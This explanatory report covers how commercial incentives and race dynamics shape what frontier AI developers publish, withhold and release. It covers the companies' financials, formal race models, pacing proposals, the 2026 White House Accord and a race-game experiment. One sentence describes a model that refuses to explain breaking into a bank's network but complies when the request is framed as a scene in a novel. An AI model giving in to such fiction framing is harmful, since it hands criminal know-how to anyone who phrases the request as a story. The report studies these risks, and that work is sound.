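# Commercial incentives and race dynamics in how frontier AI developers release and evaluate knowledge

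## What do AI developers know, how do they share it, and how do they make money?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. To train such a model, a company runs vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts and answers well. This takes so many specialised chips that universities cannot afford it. As a result, a few companies were the first to learn much of what is known about the strongest models.

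AI developers sell what they build and compete with one another. Commercial incentives give them reasons to publish some of their knowledge, withhold some, and release models sooner. Race dynamics add to the pressure because each competitor's speed gives the others a reason to go faster or take more risk. It is unclear how much of developers' conduct this explains, partly because it is hard to tell from outside why a company keeps a result to itself. The company may be protecting its revenue, it may fear that criminals would use the result, or its staff may never have found the time to write it up.

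### What developers know

A capability finding is knowledge of how to make models stronger, or of how strong they are. The most famous example is the transformer, a design that changed how models read and write text, which Google researchers published in June 2017. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) recounts how OpenAI then used it to develop the models behind ChatGPT. A rival with comparable computing power could eventually find a method like this independently. A university group might have the idea but could seldom test it at full scale. Measuring how strong a finished model is takes far fewer resources, and anyone who can use the model can try. Before release, though, only the developer's staff and the people they invite can use it. The deployment lag is the time between when a model exists inside a company and when outsiders can observe it.

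Safety findings concern how models fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. For example, a developer's staff might discover that their model refuses to explain how to break into a bank's network but complies when the request is framed as a scene in a novel. An outsider with a subscription could discover that too, given enough time. It is harder for an outsider to find out why the model complies, since the answer may lie in the weights or the training data. It is also harder for an outsider to notice a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, because only the developer has access to that many.

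An impact finding is knowledge of what deployed models do to users, jobs, markets or institutions. An example would be a finding that people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day see less of their friends. Outsiders can study impacts using surveys, employment statistics, court records and payment data. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), data from the company-spending firm Ramp put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. But a payment record shows only that a business bought access to a model, while the developer can look at what the business asked the model to do. Logs of those requests could help an economist investigate whether AI caused a fall in hiring in some occupation.

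### How knowledge leaves the company

Developers release what they know through several channels, and an outsider learns something different from each.

| Channel | What an outsider can learn | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method and the experiments behind it, sometimes in enough detail to repeat them | Training data, failed attempts, improvements that current products depend on |
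| System card, a report of tests of a model's abilities and risks, usually published at release | The results that the developer chose to report | Most raw results, and most of the training method |
| Product, such as a chatbot | How the model behaves in ordinary use | The reasons for that behaviour, and records of everyone else's use |
| Paid access through a programming interface | How the model behaves across thousands of systematic tests | Weights and training data |
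| Open weights, the release of the model's parameters | How the finished model computes its answers, and how it behaves after modification | Training data and method, unless the developer publishes them too |
| Announcement | That a result exists, and what the company wants known about it | The evidence |

A company can help its competitors even by announcing a result without the method, because they learn that the result is possible and therefore which experiments are worth paying for.

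AI developers sometimes publish only part of a result. Cohere, a Toronto company, released a model called Aya in February 2024 that works in 101 languages, along with the data behind it, so that anyone could recreate it. For its other models, Cohere withholds proprietary data and some performance improvements, citing business and safety reasons. The business-software firm ServiceNow told Hemmadi that it is less likely to publish about technologies it is building into products. When it does, it replaces its own datasets with public ones, so readers learn the method but cannot see how well it works on the data the company cares about.

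Securities law also requires a company to file a detailed account of its business before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first such filing from a major AI developer. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders learn about its finances mostly from investor documents and people who talk to journalists. The two companies' figures therefore differ in quality.

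### How developers earn and spend

Developers sell subscriptions to individuals and sell businesses access to models, often priced by use. Anthropic relies heavily on business customers. OpenAI started with a mass consumer product, but its president said in November 2026 that businesses now bring in most of its revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI has also shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February, and said in August that they were on course to earn $1 billion a year.

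Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to buying computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of how the business performed, because most of it is an accounting charge for the rise in value of the company's convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares.

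Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Only $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is in no immediate trouble. But to earn the money back it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, as Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave whenever they like. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts this mismatch at the centre of the company's financial risk.

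OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, up almost half from the second quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so the company lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss leaves out employees' pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

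Both companies depend on investors' confidence in their future growth. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of that day at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is more than 25 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if buyers expect much more growth. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027 and was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

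These companies have to consider more than profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. But whatever its other goals, a company with $895 billion in commitments has to keep its customers.

### What a lead is worth

If a developer earns $17 billion a quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month, and a tenth of that comes from having the best model on the market, a six-month lead is worth about $3.4 billion. If the developer publishes the method behind its lead and a rival catches up in three months instead of six, the paper costs it about $1.7 billion. The one-tenth share is invented, and the calculation leaves out customers who stay out of habit after the lead is gone. Still, the true share would have to be very small before a company with these revenues could treat publication as free.

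Leads in this market come and go within months. Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic, whose growth had dropped from 144% to 47%. Dina reports that Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and a push into agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for the user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slowdown with a period when its models compared badly with its rivals' in practical use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Some slowdown was surely coming anyway, since few companies can more than double their sales every quarter for long.

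Competition lowers prices as well as sales. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan sees this as a possible sign of pressure from cheaper rivals. A developer with a clearly better model has less need to match a rival's discount.

Publishing a method can shorten a developer's lead by letting competitors skip some of the work behind it. EleutherAI, a loose collective of researchers with little money, wanted to build a model like OpenAI's GPT-3. Searching for good training settings is one of the expensive parts of such a project, because each trial uses computing time. OpenAI had published its settings in the GPT-3 paper, and EleutherAI based its own on them and skipped most of the search. A rich competitor would benefit less, since it can pay for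 the search, but it would still avoid some failed trials.

### Why publish at all

Developers publish a good deal despite these large drawbacks, and some of their reasons are commercial.

Recruiting is probably the oldest reason for AI companies to publish research. Researchers make their names through papers, so a company that forbids publishing asks recruits to give up visibility in their field. American technology firms that hired university scientists in the mid-2010s let them keep publishing. Published research also reassures buyers, who can rarely judge an AI system by looking at it. ServiceNow's head of research, Nicolas Chapados, told Hemmadi that his group's work helps prove to potential customers and hires that the firm is serious about AI. Regulators face a similar problem to buyers. A developer that publishes its safety tests can point to them when officials ask how it handles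 risk, and if the tests become widely used, the developer will have helped choose how others judge it.

Publishing can also set technical standards. The chipmaker Nvidia released the code of Megatron, its system for training large language models, but not the trained model. This suits Nvidia's business because people who train models with its code will want its chips. If they could download a finished model, they might not need to train one.

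A company can use outside science only if it employs people who can follow it. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. Chapados says part of his 55-person group's role is to pick out the new developments that deserve the company's attention. Working in the open also brings in outside help. Thousands of independent researchers contributed to Aya, and Cohere says what it learned from the project improved its commercial model Command R+ in Arabic, Korean and Simplified Chinese.

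Most of this comes from executives describing their own firms, and saying that a company publishes because it values science makes the company look good. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, instead told Hemmadi that publishing papers makes sense only once a start-up is profitable. His own firm was busy shipping products, and had applied for a patent on using language models in search. The benefits of publication arrive slowly and are hard to measure, so a company short of money may not wait for them.

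The balance between these reasons has shifted over time. In the 2010s the large company laboratories published much as universities did, and methods circulated freely. Socher remembers everyone publishing "all the time", though there were exceptions. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for some months in 2019, and in 2022 Google described its LaMDA and PaLM models in papers without releasing them. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it became clear how much money companies could make by selling models. The following year Google reportedly decided to hold research papers until it had used the findings in its products, partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* also quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who called his company's earlier openness "wrong" for a different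 reason, that very powerful AI would be too dangerous to share. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, thought in 2024 that the change had already affected the technology. In her view, openly released models were close to proprietary ones in handling text, which laboratories had worked on while they still published, but lagged well behind in combining text with images and sound, which came later.

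## Why would competition make developers less careful, and does secrecy help?

A developer that stops publishing keeps its lead for longer and leaves its rivals unsure how far behind they are. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have used formal models to study whether this uncertainty makes a race safer or more dangerous. A modeller writes down what each competitor wants and knows, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. Several of these models produce opposite results about secrecy, largely because they differ in what the rivals are hiding and whether a rival could react if it found out.

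### Why a narrow lead leaves little room for care

Later modellers still start from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

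A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hatred. For a company, e can measure the money it loses when a rival succeeds first, so e is high in a market where the winner takes nearly all the revenue and lower in one with room for several profitable firms.

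Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can still win by setting its safety level more than D below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower would win with a level just under s − D, and winning would be worth that same amount to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore does better by undercutting the leader when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s greater than D/e. The leader can set its safety level as high as D/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Once D is at least as large as e, the leader can take full precautions.

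With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4. The follower could win with safety of 0.2, which is worth 0.2, or lose and get half of 0.4, which is also 0.2. It therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader, who wins and runs a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the lead would raise the risk to 80%.

### Do rivals race harder when they can see each other?

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows anyone's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

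| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing about either team's capability cannot tell when taking fewer precautions would help it. In the top row, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%. With enmity of 1, this raises its expected utility by 0.005. But the team now also runs a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by the same amount. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so both take full precautions. When both capabilities are public, the teams can see whether they are close, and in a close race the leader has to cut its precautions to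 stay ahead.

The paper's abstract states this as a general rule that danger increases as teams know more about each other and themselves. The bottom row is an exception, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. When enmity is low and precautions set a team back a long way, a team that knows only its own capability takes less than full precautions even if its rival is far behind. Even the strongest possible team in that row chooses safety of only 0.67. If it could see that its rival was more than 0.5 behind, it would take full precautions.

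The first column isn't a policy option either, because a company that hides its test results from competitors still knows them itself. Secrecy in practice therefore means the middle column, where the risk is lower than in the last column in one row and higher in the other.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what decides between the two. It keeps most of Armstrong and colleagues' model but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much. When decisiveness is low, a team that is slightly ahead wins only slightly more often than its rival. When it is very high, the smallest lead settles the race, and the model gives Armstrong and colleagues' results as a special case.

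Revealing capabilities may lead rivals to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. The net effect depends on decisiveness, or how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, disclosure makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness exceeds 6. At that value, a team that leads by 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning. Below it, a small lead helps less, so close rivals have less reason to cut safety and disclosure makes the race safer.

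Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. Secrecy intensified the race, because the United States hurried to build missiles and had 40 to the Soviets' 4 by the time it learned the truth in 1961. In the case of Sputnik, information intensified the race instead. President Eisenhower had given his own satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of October 1957 showed everyone how close the competitors were, and the first American satellite flew four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the theory, and the missile case shows haste and expense more than carelessness, so the cases make the mechanisms believable but don't test them.

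The market for AI models looks more like a race of low decisiveness. Anthropic and OpenAI have swapped places in quarterly revenue, and both still earn billions. If developers see it that way, disclosure is better than secrecy in the race model. But if a developer believes the first company to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, it would act as if decisiveness were very high, and news of a close rival would be dangerous.

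A wide gap between competitors doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But when enmity is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. This is presumably because a follower with no other way of winning has little to lose by taking the risk.

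The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also fits AI badly, since every developer near the frontier runs and sells powerful models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides take fewer, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care but still bears the whole loss in performance. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5, and no team knows its own capability or its rivals', teams that were already short of full safety reduce safety by a further quarter.

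### Openness about safety and openness about capability

Besides how strong a model is, a developer can tell rivals how to build one or how to make one safe. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is probably good on balance. He worries that openness about source code, scientific insights and possibly capability could make the race closer in its final stages.

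If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design and test, and that nobody can begin until the rest of the AI works. A developer a year ahead could take the six months and keep its lead, but one only a month ahead would lose it, and among many close competitors at least one is likely to go on without safeguards. Precautions that reduce performance create the same problem. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use the safe one without falling behind.

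This is the D/e result again, with D measured in months. It applies to capability findings but barely to safety findings, because publishing a precaution makes rivals more careful without making them much faster. In practice the two kinds of finding overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. Bostrom also sees a benefit in sharing methods, because it would make a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Someone who fears concentrated power more than accidents could accept his whole analysis of the race and still prefer openness.

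### When seeing a rival makes restraint possible

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, teams choose their precautions once, but real developers release models several times a year, watch each other and react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In that model, it helps if the firms can see what each other is doing.

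Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, called racing. The faster a firm goes, the faster its capability grows. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. As long as the stronger firm's capability stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, both firms face a constant or growing chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. Pacing means keeping level with the threshold. The firms care only about profit, which increases with a firm's own capability and falls with its rival's.

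In this example, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 1, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a rate of 0.5. The threshold rises at speed 0.5, the firms discount future profit at a rate of 1, and the hazard above the threshold is constant.

If both firms pace, each one's profit grows at a rate of 0.25, half the net gain of 0.5. Discounted at a rate of 1, that stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 times the initial rate of profit. If both race, profit grows at 0.5 but disaster may end it, so the stream is worth 1/(0.5 + hazard). The two streams are worth the same when the hazard is 0.25. Below that, both racing is worth more to each firm than both pacing, so no threat or promise can sustain pacing.

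At a hazard of 0.5, a firm loses exactly as much from pacing as it gains, even against a rival that always races. Giving up one unit of capability lets it stay at the threshold for two units of time. This divides its profit by e, but it also avoids a cumulative hazard of 1 (two units of time at 0.5), which would have reduced its expected profit by the same factor. At any higher hazard the firm prefers to pace, so pacing needs no enforcement at 0.5 or above.

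At intermediate hazards, between 0.25 and 0.5, pacing survives only if the deployment lag is short enough (Fudenberg and Koh, Proposition 4). Each firm paces only because it expects that cheating would make its rival start racing, and during the lag it can race unobserved and build up a lead before the rival responds. At a hazard of 0.4, pacing is worth 1.33. Cheating is worth 1.11 with no lag, 1.32 with a lag of one time unit and 1.42 with a lag of two, and the break-even lag is about 1.13. At a hazard of 0.3, where the firms fear disaster less, the break-even lag is only about 0.29.

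Converting these numbers to calendar time requires a discount rate. One time unit is the period over which discounting shrinks future profit by about 63%. For a firm that discounts at 25% a year, that is four years, so a limit of 1.13 would be about four and a half years, and the other rates in the example would use the same four-year unit. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the example shows the direction of the lag's effect, but a regulator can't use it to determine how many months are too many.

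This result is more compatible with the earlier ones than it seems. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use that knowledge to check whether its rival is keeping to the safe pace, and respond if it isn't. So secrecy protects against a last-minute rush to cut precautions but undermines longer-term restraint. Longer-term restraint seems to matter more in an industry of repeated releases, unless developers come to believe that the next model will decide the race.

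Visibility isn't enough to prevent racing, though. At intermediate hazards, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so even if each can see what the other is doing. Both must also believe that the danger is substantial, because executives who put the hazard below 0.25 would race even in full view of each other.

Faster safety progress also helps, because developers give up less by pacing. If the threshold in the example rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two critical hazards drop from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing would then last at any lag, where before it collapsed after a short one. Developers who want to pace therefore have a selfish reason to publish safety findings, a practice Bostrom favours on other grounds.

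### How much of the speed comes from competition?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three developers during a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that can automate the engineering of other AI systems and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. In the model, racing developers finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

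Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win by finishing early, although someone wins it however fast the developers move. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe would destroy what all three developers stand to gain, but each counts only its own loss.

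Gan compares the forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing developer requires 8.3 points, made up of the same 0.25 for waiting, 0.5 because of the hazard externality and 7.5 because of the contest. He then removes the forces one at a time.

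| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

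Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, that average drops to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force.

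The 18 months, the 75% probability and the number of developers are inputs to the model. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are the group's judgments. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and he adjusts the strength of the contest until the model reproduces that share. The contest then looks large because, as he says, nothing else in the model could explain such fast research. He also assumes the size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power.

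The calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because then no strength of contest makes developers choose the assumed share. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. The surveys don't ask about development at full speed, for which the estimates should be higher, but some experts would probably still put the probability below 12%. The 69 months come from cutting research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. With a 12-month limit, which a government might conceivably agree to, the risk falls only to 47%.

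A comparison between policies holds despite these doubts. When one developer alone slows to the coordinated share, it gives up most of its chance of winning, and the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% because their chances of the prize are already better. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

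Gan's result on open publication seems to conflict with Bostrom's. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. A developer that speeds up its own private research keeps all the time it saves but counts only a third of the harm. If its findings reach everyone immediately, it gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the harm, so it weighs the two as the industry would. In the model, racing then slows to the pace of the common rule.

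Bostrom expects sharing to make the race tighter because he imagines more developers starting from the same point and still competing for the last step. In Gan's version, there is no last step to compete for and the number of developers stays fixed. Gan concedes that real publication would fall short of this, because a delay would give the publisher a head start, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the papers too. Each of these brings the situation closer to the one Bostrom fears, so partial openness about methods could be worse than full openness or full secrecy. Developers practise partial openness when they publish some methods and withhold the ones their products depend on.

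### Could competition make developers more careful?

More competitors usually mean more danger in these models, but not always. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if capabilities range from 0 to 1. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, so that skill matters far more than shortcuts, the same change lowers the probability from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

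Gan's model contains a milder exception, in which an extra competitor makes each developer slightly more careful. This happens when each new system adds its own danger instead of taking a share of the existing danger. A racing developer will then accept a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3 points with three developers, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. The total danger still rises in Gan's calculations because more systems can fail. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

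A more familiar objection is that the models leave out customers and courts. A bank that loses money because of an AI system's mistake can change supplier, and a person harmed by a chatbot can sue. Competition then rewards care, because a careful company gains sales and avoids damages.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such penalty, but one is easy to add. Suppose the team responsible for a disaster loses an extra 0.5, half the value of success, on top of what everyone loses. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower now risks more by undercutting the leader on safety, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 before the follower is tempted. With a penalty of 1.5, the leader can take full precautions, so liability can improve safety without reducing the prize for winning.

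This argument is strong for failures that customers notice and courts can trace, such as wrong answers, leaked data or a harmful conversation, but it weakens as the harm grows. A company can't pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that point don't deter it any further, and a buyer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to hurt strangers. The race models deal mostly with these larger disasters. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Only experiments can show whether people under competitive pressure behave anything like these equilibria predict.

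### The pacing proposals and the White House Accord

In 2026 people inside the industry began to make the same argument about their own companies. On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Its central request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). By September the statement had 1,386 signatories.

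The statement calls for the means to slow down, but not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon have to slow and that no company can risk slowing down alone.

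In September Amodei went further in an essay, *We must pace the frontier*, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as advocating slower development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. That dispute can't be settled with the models, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' position whether or not that was their motive.

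Of the models here, Gan's most directly supports the claim that a company can't usefully slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about what companies could do without a government, if the companies judge the danger to be high and can see each other's progress. The claim that slowing down alone is useless is also convenient for the companies, since each can endorse a slowdown but keep racing until someone else arranges one.

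President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). Gan describes four layers of control that each company is to put in place: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee, also independent, that reviews what the other three find. The six companies also agreed to hold regular meetings to settle on common safety standards.

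Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because a developer gains as much as before from finishing early. It could still make the race less dangerous. If every developer raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in his model would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would cancel part of the benefit by responding to the lower danger with more capability research, raising it from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.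 But the accord doesn't require any particular safety share, so even the smaller reduction depends on what the companies decide to do with their audits.

The text of the accord mentions that the four layers could later become compulsory, but even then each company would decide its own speed. A rule on speed would raise a legal difficulty of its own, because competition authorities are wary of rivals who agree to hold back. Gan thinks a safety standard for research can be distinguished from an agreement on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

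A smaller change would be to make some of the audit results public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when rivals learn about unreleased models sooner, and they suggest arranging this through embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer. The accord doesn't require its auditors to publish anything, but they could report how strong a company's internal models are without revealing the methods used to build them, which Bostrom worries about. Rivals would then learn about the models sooner.

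## Do experiments show that racing lowers care and quality?

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to close or easy races, so they have studied substitutes: paid volunteers and language models playing a simple race game, biologists hurrying to publish, and programmers releasing modified AI models. The study of biologists gives the strongest evidence that racing lowers quality. The game, which was designed to resemble AI development, gives weaker evidence, mainly because it had no comparison group of players who weren't racing.

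### A race game with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them up and told each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, with more for Unsafe choices.

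A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting their data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added after seeing how the first players behaved, chose Unsafe somewhat more often,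 at 64%.

The failure of the first hypothesis is surprising given the rules. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and only 7 at 90%. But each player is tempted to choose Unsafe once, because doing so against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize instead of half. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, this raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99.

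The threat of retaliation can remove this temptation to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibria among four simple strategies. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's last move, so neither would ever choose Unsafe. Real players in that group chose Unsafe more than half the time, which is far from equilibrium, even though the theory predicts the safest play there.

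### Did players react to their rivals?

After both hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Any patterns found this way need to be replicated in a new experiment, because testing enough combinations will turn up some by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on a rival's previous Unsafe choice is 0.607 for players who had themselves just chosen Safe. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore about 1.8 times (e^0.607) as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

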